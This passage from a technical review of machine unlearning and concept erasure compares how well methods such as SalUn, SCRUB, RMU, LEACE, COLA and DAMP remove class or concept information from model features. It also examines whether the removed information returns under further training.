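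The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. IDI trains new layers to detect the class, while restoration relies on the treated model's own later layers to classify it. Bad-T trains a model to match an untrained network's outputs on forgotten images, so its later layers may have learned to turn bird features into uninformative scores. If so, the class is still readable from the features, but strengthening them would not bring back the answer "bird", and the class is disconnected from the output, at least under this intervention. Jeon and colleagues got high accuracy from new heads on frozen Bad-T encoders, which supports this explanation, though they used ResNet-18. Differences in training settings could still account for part of the conflict, since the two groups trained their own Bad-T models.

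L1-sparse is a problem for the restoration test in the other direction. On the vision transformer, its features hold less information about the class than the retrained model's, yet its restored accuracy is 99.4%. If the two groups' models are comparable, high restored accuracy is weak evidence about how much information the treated model kept, as the donor objection predicts.

Running both tests on the same Bad-T model would remove the differences in training. The auditor could also pass that model's layer-9 activations to the original model's remaining layers and head. Those layers would receive no features from the original, so if they still classified birds correctly, the information must have survived in the treated model. If they did not, a new classifier trained on the same activations could show whether the class was still readable in another form.

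## Whether the removal lasts under further training

Most owners change a treated model again, by fine-tuning it on new data, adapting it to another task or processing another deletion request. Bad-T may leave bird features in the network and only stop the later layers from turning them into the answer "bird". In that case, the suppression lasts only until someone trains those layers again. ART and the transplants test a model at one moment, so linking their results to the effects of later training requires separate evidence.

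### Equal outputs from different features

Dolgova and colleagues prove that a single training step can make two models that agree produce different outputs. For example, a retrained model and an unlearned model might each have one feature and both output 1 for the same image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 1, and both heads take a gradient step of size 0.1.

| | Retrained | Unlearned |
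|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 2 |
| Head weight | 1 | ½ |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Head weight after the step | 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 | ½ − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 |
| Output after the step | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The size of the feature counts twice, once in the update of the weight and once when the new weight multiplies the feature. In general, a step on image i changes the output for image j by −η(φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ))gᵢ, where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient. Two models with equal outputs have the same gᵢ, so any gap that opens between them comes from the dot products. Their Proposition 3.1 adds up the gaps over all images:

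sum over i of ‖Fᵢ(retrained) − Fᵢ(unlearned)‖² ÷ (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K(retrained) − K(unlearned)‖²

Fᵢ holds a model's outputs on all the images after a step on image i, and K is the table of dot products between the images' feature vectors. In the example, the left side is 0.3² ÷ 0.1² = 9 and the right side is (1 − 4)² = 9.

CKA can miss such a gap because it ignores overall scale. If one encoder's features are exactly twice another's, its head learns four times as fast. Rotating the features leaves K unchanged, so it doesn't affect later training of the head.

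The proposition covers only one step, and some of the gap may close in later steps. If the loss in the example is half the squared output, the two outputs are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.6 at each step, so both approach zero. The proposition also applies to any two models, including two retrained from different random seeds. A gap is therefore evidence against a treatment only if it is larger than the gaps between retrained models.

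The same update rule shows why a decoupled shortcut may not stay decoupled. In the two-feature bird example used for ART, the head (2, 0) ignores the background, so amplifying the background changes nothing. Suppose the owner fine-tunes this head on data in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. One step of size 1 on the average gradient moves the head to about (2.12, −0.09), so water now counts slightly against "landbird". On balanced groups, the same step would leave the background weight at zero. The head can pick up the background only because the features still contain it, so a model with a low WGA drop under ART can still relearn the shortcut when fine-tuned on skewed data.

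### Eight unlearning methods after a change of task

Dolgova and colleagues then tested how real treatments behave under further training. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and trained 20 copies of each model. The treatments include influence unlearning (IU), which estimates how the deleted examples changed the weights and reverses that change; AMUN, which trains on adversarial versions of the deleted images; representation unlearning, which alters the features directly; and LTD, an earlier method by Dolgova and Stich.

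The comparison finds the main patterns of variation in each model's features across a set of images, then groups the patterns that recur across copies. Each recurring pattern in the retrained models gets a strength w and a penalty d, which ranges from 0 if the treated models have a close match to nearly 1 if they have nothing like it. The discrepancy is ‖w × d‖ ÷ ‖w‖, where w and d are multiplied pattern by pattern. If the retrained models have two patterns of strengths 4 and 3, and the treated models closely match the stronger one but have nothing like the weaker one, the discrepancy is about 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

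For the last two columns of the table, Dolgova and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new head to recognise the flowers in Flowers-102, a dataset of flower photographs.

| Model | Retain / forget accuracy | Missing features on flowers | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% / 0.0% | 0 | 90.3% |
| IU | 100% / 100% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 100% / 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
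| LTD | 97.4% / 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 94.9% / 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1% / 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2% / 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 93.7% / 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 93.3% / 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Seven of the eight methods have a forget accuracy below 3%, but their accuracy on flowers differs by ten points. Accuracy on flowers falls as more of the retrained models' features go missing, with NegGrad+ the only exception. However, this comparison measures damage rather than removal, since IU forgot nothing and still comes closest to the retrained models on flowers. The original model does just as well, with a discrepancy of 0.049 and an accuracy of 89.7%.

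The choice of data for a new head can hide what an encoder retains. When Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on only the retained classes, forget accuracy was 0.0% for every method, including IU. A head trained without a class learns not to predict it, as with the head-only treatments, so an auditor who replaces the head this way is applying another unlearning treatment.

The relearning test trains a new head on the retained data and half of the forgotten images, then measures accuracy on all the forgotten images. Apart from IU and the original model, the methods whose features differ most from those of the retrained models also end up furthest from the retrained models' accuracy after relearning. Some recover more accuracy than a retrained model, and others less. Representation unlearning is closest to retraining on the ordinary accuracy measures, but it has the largest feature discrepancy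 on the forgotten images and one of the largest accuracy gaps after relearning.

IU and the original model form a separate cluster, off the trend that the damaged models follow on the discrepancy from retraining. An auditor most needs to catch these cases because their features are almost untouched. An auditor who uses this discrepancy also needs the distance from the original model to tell features that never changed from features that changed in the wrong way.

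A correlation across so few methods doesn't show whether the missing features cause the differences. To test this, Dolgova and colleagues added the missing responses from a retrained model to the treated model's features, removed responses that the retrained models lack, and trained a new head. For SalUn, adding the missing responses recovered most of the loss on flowers, and combining this with the removal brought relearning closer to that of a retrained model. Adding random responses helped less or not at all.

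The random responses are a lenient control. For relearning, at least, they are projections of the treated model's own features, so they give the head no new information, whereas the targeted responses come from a network that transfers well. A stricter control would add other responses from the retrained model, ones the treated model already matches.

### When removing a shortcut requires a new feature

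All this assumes that the original model has the right features and the treatment should keep them. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which it never learned them. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a shortcut that always agrees with the label, and two further numbers whose product carries a second signal. If 1% of the data is to be forgotten, the data look like this, with c as the strength of the shortcut:

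| | Share of data | Shortcut | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 99% | c × label | 0.01 × label |
| Forgotten | 1% | c × label | −0.99 × label |

Over the whole dataset, the product's average agreement with the label is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. A network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never starts to use the product. After deletion, both the product and the shortcut agree with the label in every remaining example. In the small network that Dolgova and colleagues analyse, the part that computes the product grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the shortcut's weight grows steadily. With enough training, the shortcut becomes negligible compared with the product.

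The construction works for any forget set smaller than half the data, and unlearning methods perform poorly on it. If ε is the forgotten share, unlearning by training on random labels leaves the shortcut stronger than the product feature by a factor of (1 − ε) ÷ 2ε, which is 49.5 for ε = 1%. Adding fine-tuning on the retained data does not change this ratio. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the two features as a retrained model, but under some settings it takes almost as long as retraining.

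Debiasing methods that only reweight or remove features cannot fix the model in the construction. Its original encoder contains nothing about the product, so no new head could use the product, and erasing the shortcut would leave the model guessing. DFR works on Waterbirds because the pretrained encoder already recognises birds. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network without ImageNet pretraining is a milder real example of the problem, because a new head could only partly correct it. Making a shortcut unreadable is therefore a good result only if the model can still do its task without it.

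The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. The proof requires a forgotten group whose product signal is 99 times as large as everyone else's and opposite in sign. Deleting the 240 conflicting images from Waterbirds would have the reverse effect, because the background would then predict the bird perfectly.

### What a relearning test has to control

Relearning tests usually train the whole treated model and record how soon the old behaviour returns. A fast return suggests that the information was never removed, but speed alone is hard to interpret. For example, BiasShift with β = 15 and with β = 30 produces two models with zero forget accuracy and identical features. If later training adjusts only the constants, each step on a forgotten image raises that class's constant by nearly the same amount, so the β = 30 model needs about twice as many steps to recover. It would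 look more thoroughly unlearned even though both models contain the same information.

Matching the treated models' starting accuracy keeps a model that forgot less from having a head start, but the models can still differ in how strongly the treatment suppressed the output, as the BiasShift example shows. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to a more basic problem, the lack of a baseline. The number of steps it takes for accuracy to return does not by itself show whether the model retained the material or learned it again.

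One approach defines removal as leaving weights that don't depend on what the removed fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had contained that date, a model that had lost this fact should have the same weights after unlearning, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero. This definition suits facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

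The test applies unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The tester then trains the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and asks it about the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so this training can improve the held-out answers only by undoing a general tendency to suppress them.

Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They report a recovery rate:

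accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had reduced retained accuracy by no more than 5%. Accuracy on held-out dates still returned to a high level after much stronger unlearning with RMU, which had lowered retained accuracy to 25%.

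The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on these four-option questions. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8% after retraining, which is 79% of the original's margin over chance. Deeb and Roger also report the best result over several training settings, which inflates the rate slightly more. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a recovery of this size.

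Two controls make the result convincing. In the first, the researchers took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so training on some birthdays did not reveal the others. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the model certainly still had the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

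A failed recovery is less informative than a successful one, because the treatment could have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, in which case uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The result also depends on the training settings. RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult, failed when Deeb and Roger searched over a wider range of settings.

Recovery was also weaker for facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning. For the invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason: facts added by fine-tuning can be removed without losing other useful knowledge by going back to the earlier weights, while knowledge from pretraining is entangled with that other knowledge. In the paper's tests on models that answer questions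 about images, performance on invented identities and landmarks collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge of real ones decayed slowly. A benchmark that first inserts fictional facts may therefore overstate how durable an unlearning method is.

### Recovery without any forgotten examples

Testing with held-out facts is hard to adapt to an image class, because a model that trains on one photograph of an airplane learns something about all the others. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting individual images instead of a class. They chose 500 of the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, all atypical images that models tend to misclassify unless trained on them. A ResNet-18 retrained without these images labels fewer than half of them correctly.

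After unlearning with SCRUB, random labels or Circuit Breakers, accuracy on the deleted images was near that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on only the retained images. Accuracy on the deleted airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy did not change. Because the fine-tuning used none of the deleted images, the information must have come from the treated weights.

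Atypical images are essential to the test because the retrained model classifies typical or randomly chosen airplanes almost perfectly from the start, so the test cannot distinguish it from one that still holds information about the deleted images. The contrast was even clearer when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. The retrained model's accuracy stayed very low even after training on 100 of the deleted images, while many treated models again reached nearly 100% on the rest.

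Siddiqui and colleagues found that the best predictor of resistance to further training was the distance between the treated and original weights, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers barely move the weights, and the removed information returns almost completely. Fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights moves them further and resists better. As a second, less reliable diagnostic, the researchers mixed the original and treated weights in varying proportions. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, but it collapsed at intermediate proportions when they mixed the original and retrained models.

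Features alone can be a misleading guide to whether unlearning will last. Circuit Breakers explicitly pushes the features of forgotten images away from the original model's, yet it was among the easiest methods to reverse. A treatment can change the features substantially through a small change in the weights, which a little ordinary training can undo.

These results do not apply to deleting a whole class, because the retained data here still included 4,500 airplanes. When a whole class is missing, training on the rest lowers its score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with one deleted CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuning the whole network on retained data left forget accuracy at 47.7% on average, about half the original level, with large differences between runs. By contrast, a debiased model's old training data still contain both bird types and the misleading backgrounds, so further training on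 them could revive the shortcut or teach it again.

### Reversible forgetting in language models

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies unlearning in language models by whether relearning restores performance on the forgotten material and whether unlearning also ruined performance on everything else.

| | Relearning restores the forgotten material | Relearning does not restore it |
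|---|---|---|
| Other performance survives | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| Other performance collapses | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

The top right cell is the goal, but only one reported case seems to reach it. A single round of unlearning usually fell in the top left cell. In Yi-6B, for example, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model on retained text lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 71.0% at the gentlest setting. One pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text raised it to about 77%. A long series of deletion requests could make performance collapse, sometimes permanently.

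The single-round result is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. The model was retrained on the entire forget set, so it may have learned the material again, and it had little to regain. Xu and colleagues also tried relearning with retained or unrelated text, which restored performance more slowly, but recovery from unrelated text is harder to explain as new learning. "Irreversible" also depends on the amount of training, which they limit to a dataset the size of the forget set.

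They also found that relearning could restore models when prompting, lowering the precision of the weights and showing examples in the prompt had all failed. Those three tests change the weights little or not at all. An auditor who stops after them could mistake a collapsed but recoverable model for one that has lost the information.

Matching the starting accuracy lets a tester compare how quickly different treatments wear off. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) introduces LOCUS, which edits only the parts of a language model that matter most for a hazardous capability. Das and Roy brought models treated with different methods to about 40% accuracy on WMDP, then trained them briefly on related material. All the models recovered substantially, but those treated with LOCUS recovered more slowly at the later checkpoints. Das and Roy describe the recovery as delayed rather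 than prevented.

General damage to the model probably does not explain the delay, because LOCUS preserved more of the model's other abilities than the baselines did. But the comparison includes only treated models. Without a model that never learned the material, it is unclear how much of the rise is recovery and how much is new learning.

Ranking methods by accuracy before relearning can even put them in the wrong order. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased concepts such as Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model with four-option questions. RMU lowered accuracy to 22.8%, and a method that also edits the vectors for individual words and word pieces lowered it to 29.1%. After fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the concept, accuracy rose to 70–76% with the earlier methods, including RMU, but only to 35% with the method that also edits these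 vectors.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If the old weights make recovery easy, one remedy is to discard them and train a new model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In an experiment with language models pretrained from scratch, the teacher had never learned the material to be forgotten. One student started from a model that had learned it, and the other from random weights. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly.

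During further training on the forgotten material, the student that began with the old weights recovered the ability quickly, while the one that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. Both students had the same teacher and outputs, so the difference came from what their starting weights already encoded. The experiment therefore demonstrates Dolgova and colleagues' point more cleanly than a comparison of unlearning methods, which differ in many ways at once.

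In practice, the owner has no teacher that never learned the material, so they apply an ordinary unlearning method and distil the resulting model into a newly initialised student network. The student can imitate the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting features that still encode the forgotten material, provided that the teacher's outputs no longer reveal that material. However, training another network gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

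### Predicting relearning from features

Dolgova and colleagues provide the most direct link between a score on features and later relearning, but their result is for a frozen encoder with a new head. Siddiqui and colleagues predict recovery when the whole network trains, but they use distances between weights rather than a score on features. Neither result shows that a large WGA drop under ART, a high IDI or high restored accuracy after a transplant predicts fast relearning. They may be connected, since training has less to rebuild when a feature is intact and easily amplified. SCRUB gives reason for doubt. Its features look nearly as clean by IDI as a retrained ResNet-18's when a whole class is deleted, yet it was among the easiest methods to reverse in Siddiqui and colleagues' test on individual images.

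There is even less evidence for shortcuts. In the closest experiment, also by Dolgova and colleagues, unlearning was used to remove CIFAR-100 images in which colour indicated the class. These were sea animals with a blue border and plants with a green one, and they made up 4.64% of the training data. The experiment compared unlearned ResNet-56 models with retrained ones. Feature differences were again associated with different behaviour after relearning and transfer, and correcting them brought SalUn closer to retraining. But the experiment tested unlearning methods rather than debiasing methods and measured distance from a retrained model, so it does not show whether a treated model relies on blue water again after further training.

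Finding out whether the removal lasts would take an experiment on models such as Lu and Ji's. An experimenter could fine-tune the untreated, treated and balanced Waterbirds models on the same new images, once with balanced groups and once with 95% of the birds on matching backgrounds, and track WGA and CSR throughout. On the skewed images every model should drift towards relying on the background, so the balanced model's drift would show how much of this is new learning. If the models that failed ART drift faster than the balanced model from a similar starting CSR, and those that passed do not, restorability would have predicted the faster drift when the outputs alone could not.

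## Methods that change the features, and what they cost

If a model fails a new-head or restoration test, its features still contain the unwanted information. The owner can repair the head and leave the information in place, or try to remove the information. Researchers have worked on removal longest in text models, mostly under the name concept erasure, and some of their methods come with proofs.

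### Concept erasure

An early study showed how easily such a removal can look complete when it isn't. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the features while the encoder learns to prevent this. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same features did clearly better.

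In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. A well-known debiasing method removes each word's component along a "gender direction", so that "nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he". After this removal, a new classifier could still tell whether a word had leaned male or female about 89% of the time, down from 98%. Words that had leaned the same way also still had similar vectors.

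*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, takes the unit vector v along its weights, and replaces every feature vector x with x − (v · x)v. It repeats these steps until a new classifier can no longer predict the attribute. One round is rarely enough. Suppose the two groups' means differ by (1, 1), but the second feature is so noisy that the classifier relies on the first. Removing the first leaves the means one unit apart in the second, and the next classifier will use that difference. Each round also deletes a direction that the main task may have needed.

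LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It relies on a theorem about convex losses, such as the log loss that logistic regression minimises. If every group has the same mean features, no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The converse also holds.

The proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all groups share one mean, the classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every image the scores of that mean. If the means differ, a classifier that makes a constant guess can lower its loss by shifting its weights slightly towards the difference.

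For an attribute with two values, LEACE changes each feature vector to

r(x) = x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) ÷ (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the mean of all the features, Σ is their covariance matrix and c is their covariance with the attribute. Of all the linear maps (with a constant added) that equalise the means, this one moves the features least in mean squared distance.

### What equal means leave behind

Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in one group, and 3 and −3 equally often in the other. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE leaves the feature unchanged. A logistic regression probe learns a weight of zero and does no better than guessing, but a threshold of 2 on the absolute value separates the groups perfectly.

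Even a linear rule that assigns every value above 2 to the second group is right 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it limits a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. An auditor who tests a LEACE-treated model only with logistic regression would miss both rules.

QLEACE, from *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025), also equalises the groups' covariances. In the example, this would give both groups the same two values, leaving nothing to distinguish them. But groups with equal means and variances can still have different distributions. Suppose one group is split evenly between 2 and −2, and the other is at 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise split evenly between 4 and −4. Both have mean 0 and variance 4, but the absolute value again separates them.

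Cai and colleagues tested both methods using a linear probe and a small neural network (MLP) as new heads. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten classes across their 21 classification settings. ERASE-M is their own method.

| Features | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% |
| QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| ERASE-M | 0.04% | 0.09% |

After LEACE, most linear heads can't recover the classes, but most nonlinear heads still can. The remaining 22.8% accuracy does not contradict the theorem, because it was measured on test images and the theorem concerns loss on the data used to fit the map.

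*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) uses a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships. It changes the features in small steps and tracks how much useful information is lost as the attribute becomes harder for nonlinear classifiers to predict.

### Erasing an attribute that predicts the label

On Waterbirds, erasing information about the background can also erase information about the bird. The invented encoder from earlier has two features. The first is the bird type (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is the background (+1 or −1). The LEACE formula gives these results on two sets of images when the head answers according to the sign of what is left.

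| Images used to fit LEACE | What is left | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | Bird + noise | 84% | 84% |
| 95% aligned | Bird + noise − 0.9 × background | 54% | 97% |

In the skewed images, the bird feature also predicts the background. LEACE has to remove that connection too, so it subtracts most of the background signal from the bird feature. On aligned images, where the bird appears against its usual background, the two signals nearly cancel. Worst-group accuracy falls from 84% to 54%, and the model's errors are now mostly on aligned images.

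Removing all information about the background from the features limits accuracy on skewed data, whatever method is used. Suppose half of the images show water and half show land, and waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land. If the features contain no information about the background, the model must predict "waterbird" for the same share q of images on both. Its error rate is then at least 0.95 − q on water and q − 0.05 on land. These average to 45%, so its accuracy on this data cannot exceed 55%. On balanced groups, the same argument gives no limit below 100%.

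Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, choose the map to preserve the features' covariance with the label. In the skewed example, their condition multiplies the leftover feature by about five without changing any predictions. Preserving the covariance can help when the old head is kept, because its weights were fitted to features of the original size, but refitting the head can also account for the change in size.

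The owner should therefore fit the erasure on balanced groups, or separately within each bird type. A background probe needs the same precaution for the same reason.

### Choosing which weights to change

Class unlearning is easier in one respect, because the model's owner doesn't need to keep the forgotten label. Many methods still leave the class readable from the model's features. One popular approach, used in SalUn, updates only the weights that matter most for the forgotten class.

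Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether SalUn's selection of weights helps. They trained ResNet-18 models to forget one class using random labels. In one version they updated the weights that SalUn selects, in another they updated an equal number chosen at random, and in a third they updated all the weights. All three versions had the same starting model, objective and amount of training.

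All three left the class equally recoverable on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding the row from five images recovered the class about 52 points more often than it did in a retrained model. Habbati and colleagues attribute the lack of difference between the three to the gradients. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forgotten images was already in the last layers before any selection. SalUn's selections also overlapped heavily across forgotten classes, so they were hardly specific to the class.

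They then froze the last block and the head and trained only the earlier layers. Judged by its outputs, the model still forgot the class, but a linear classifier could still separate that class using the model's features. Updating earlier layers therefore does not guarantee that unlearning removes the information.

Freezing only the head is no guarantee either. DELETE, the method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, trains the model to match the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen head, its forget accuracy fell to 0% and its retain accuracy was 95.4%, above the retrained model's 95.1%.

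Those accuracies do not show whether a new head could recognise the class. Cai and colleagues tested ordinary DELETE models with 20 CIFAR-100 classes removed, and a new head recognised those classes 75.1% of the time. They did not test the frozen-head version, so its score may differ, but nothing in its training target would make the class unreadable.

### Class-mean classifiers

Gao and colleagues' class-mean classifier sets each row of the head's weight matrix W to the mean feature vector of its class and updates the rows as the encoder changes, so unlearning cannot succeed by reversing the forgotten class's row. The class disappears from the outputs only if the features of its images mix with those of other classes.

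They combined this head with five unlearning methods. The table shows the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The figures in brackets are probe scores for the same methods with an ordinary head.

| Method with class-mean head | Forgotten class, own head | Forgotten class, linear probe | Retained classes, own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.7% | 85.7% (92.5%) | 94.3% |
| SalUn | 78.1% | 84.7% (92.6%) | 94.3% |
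| NegGrad+ | 54.5% | 68.0% (67.1%) | 91.9% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 60.7% (74.8%) | 92.5% |
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 31.2% (85.3%) | 91.8% |
| Retrained, ordinary head | 0.0% | 77.4% | 94.7% |

In Gao and colleagues' results, the probe score is higher than the retrained model's in 11 of 30 cases, which cover five methods and six combinations of dataset and number of classes removed. This does not support their claim that their methods consistently give much lower probe scores than retraining. With random labels and SalUn, the probe recognises the removed class more often than in the retrained model. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes removed, only UNSIR gives a lower score than retraining.

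The first column shows a more serious problem. After random-label unlearning, the model itself still recognises 80.7% of the class's images, so the method has not completed even the basic task. The owner could suppress the output separately with BiasShift, but that would bring back the mismatch between head and features that the class-mean head was meant to prevent.

UNSIR is the exception, with a probe score that is 54 points lower with the class-mean head than with the ordinary head and below the retrained model's in all six combinations. Its retain accuracy is about two points below the original model's 94.0% on CIFAR-10, and about four points below the original model's on Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes removed. These results suggest that the class-mean head constrains a method that already disrupts the features, but does little for one that mainly relabels them.

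### Tighter clusters and fresh layers

COLA (collapse and align), by Jeon and colleagues, never touches the forgotten images. Its first phase trains the encoder on the retained data with a supervised contrastive loss. For an image i, this loss is

−average over p of log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ/T) ÷ sum over a of exp(zᵢ · zₐ/T)]

In the loss, p runs over the other images of the same class in the batch, a runs over all the other images, z is an image's feature vector scaled to length one, and T is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss falls when images of one class move together and away from the rest. As the retained clusters tighten, the forgotten images should fall into them, since nothing in the training separates the two. The second phase trains the whole network normally on the retained classes so that the head fits the new features.

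Layer reset (EU-k) is a more direct method that retrains the last k layers from random weights. With k = 1 it replaces only the head, and resetting every layer is full retraining. CF-k trains the same layers without resetting them. The table uses the Information Difference Index (IDI), which is 1 for the original encoder and 0 for a retrained one.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: IDI | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | ImageNet, five classes: IDI | ImageNet: test accuracy |
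|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLA | 0.010 | 95.4% | 0.040 | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 95.1% | 0.102 | 76.2% |
| EU-10 (last ten layers reset) | −0.349 | 93.6% | −0.051 | 65.8% |
| CF-10 (last ten layers trained, no reset) | −0.060 | 95.0% | 0.608 | 72.3% |
| Retrained | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 75.9% |

COLA comes closest to retraining on both datasets and loses almost no accuracy. It took 5 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 155 minutes for retraining, and just under 3 hours on ImageNet, compared with 44 hours. On CIFAR-10, a new head trained on 2% of the data recognised the forgotten class about as rarely after COLA as after retraining.

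The contrastive phase clearly matters on CIFAR-10, since plain fine-tuning on the same data leaves two thirds of the gap. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone closes most of the gap, and COLA's advantage of 0.062 over fine-tuning is only about one and a half times the standard deviation across COLA's runs (0.042).

The accuracy lost by resetting layers depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, resetting ten layers (EU-10) removes the excess information that CF-10 mostly leaves, but lowers accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10, CF-10 leaves almost no excess information even without a reset, while EU-10 loses more accuracy and pushes the information further below the reference than a deletion request requires. The model's owner can try several values of k, the number of layers reset, and keep the smallest one that passes the new-head test.

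A retrained model's features can still separate classes it was not trained on, so COLA is better suited to an owner who has to undo the influence of data than to one who wants to prevent anyone from recognising the forgotten class.

### Removing directions at every depth

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit the weights directly, without training. Their method, DAMP, divides the network into five stages and does the following at each one:

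1. Compute the mean feature vector of every class.
2. Subtract from the forgotten class's mean the part that a weighted sum of the retained means can reproduce. Scale the remainder to length one and call it q.
3. Train a probe to separate forgotten from retained images. If its accuracy is a, set α = (2a − 1) × (stage ÷ 5), or zero if a is below one half.
4. Replace the next layer's weights W with W(I − αqqᵀ).

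Suppose the retained means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the forgotten mean is (0.5, 0.2, 1). A combination of the retained means can reproduce the first two entries of the forgotten mean, so q is (0, 0, 1). At stage 3, with a probe accuracy of 90%, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The next layer then responds to the forgotten mean as if it were (0.5, 0.2, 0.52), and its response to the retained means does not change. Early layers get small edits because many classes share the features those layers detect.

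DAMP reduced forget accuracy to zero in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and number of classes. Retain accuracy usually stayed close to that of a retrained model. When one CIFAR-10 class was removed from a ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.0% after retraining. The worst case was a small five-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet with 5% of the classes removed, where retain accuracy dropped from 54.8% to 34.7%. A ResNet-18 lost about one percentage point in the same setting. Low-rank edits seem more likely to harm retain accuracy in a network where many classes share few directions.

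These accuracies cannot show whether DAMP removed anything from the features, so Hatami and colleagues also use probes to measure selectivity, which is how much a method weakens the evidence for the forgotten class without harming the retained classes. For a small network that had to forget cats and dogs, DAMP came closer to the retrained model's selectivity than the other methods they plotted.

DAMP's strongest edit, at stage 5, changes the head, so a new-head test discards it. Only the four earlier edits, whose strength α is at most 0.8, affect the features a new head receives. Those features can retain some information about the unlearned class even when the model's own head never predicts it, so the owner should probe the last layer's features before relying on DAMP.

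### Projecting only the inputs that need it

Other methods leave the network unchanged and edit the feature vectors that the encoder outputs. The simplest edit projects out the directions that distinguish the forgotten classes. *SCOPE* proves that any fixed projection of this kind must harm the retained classes by at least a minimum amount when they use the same directions.

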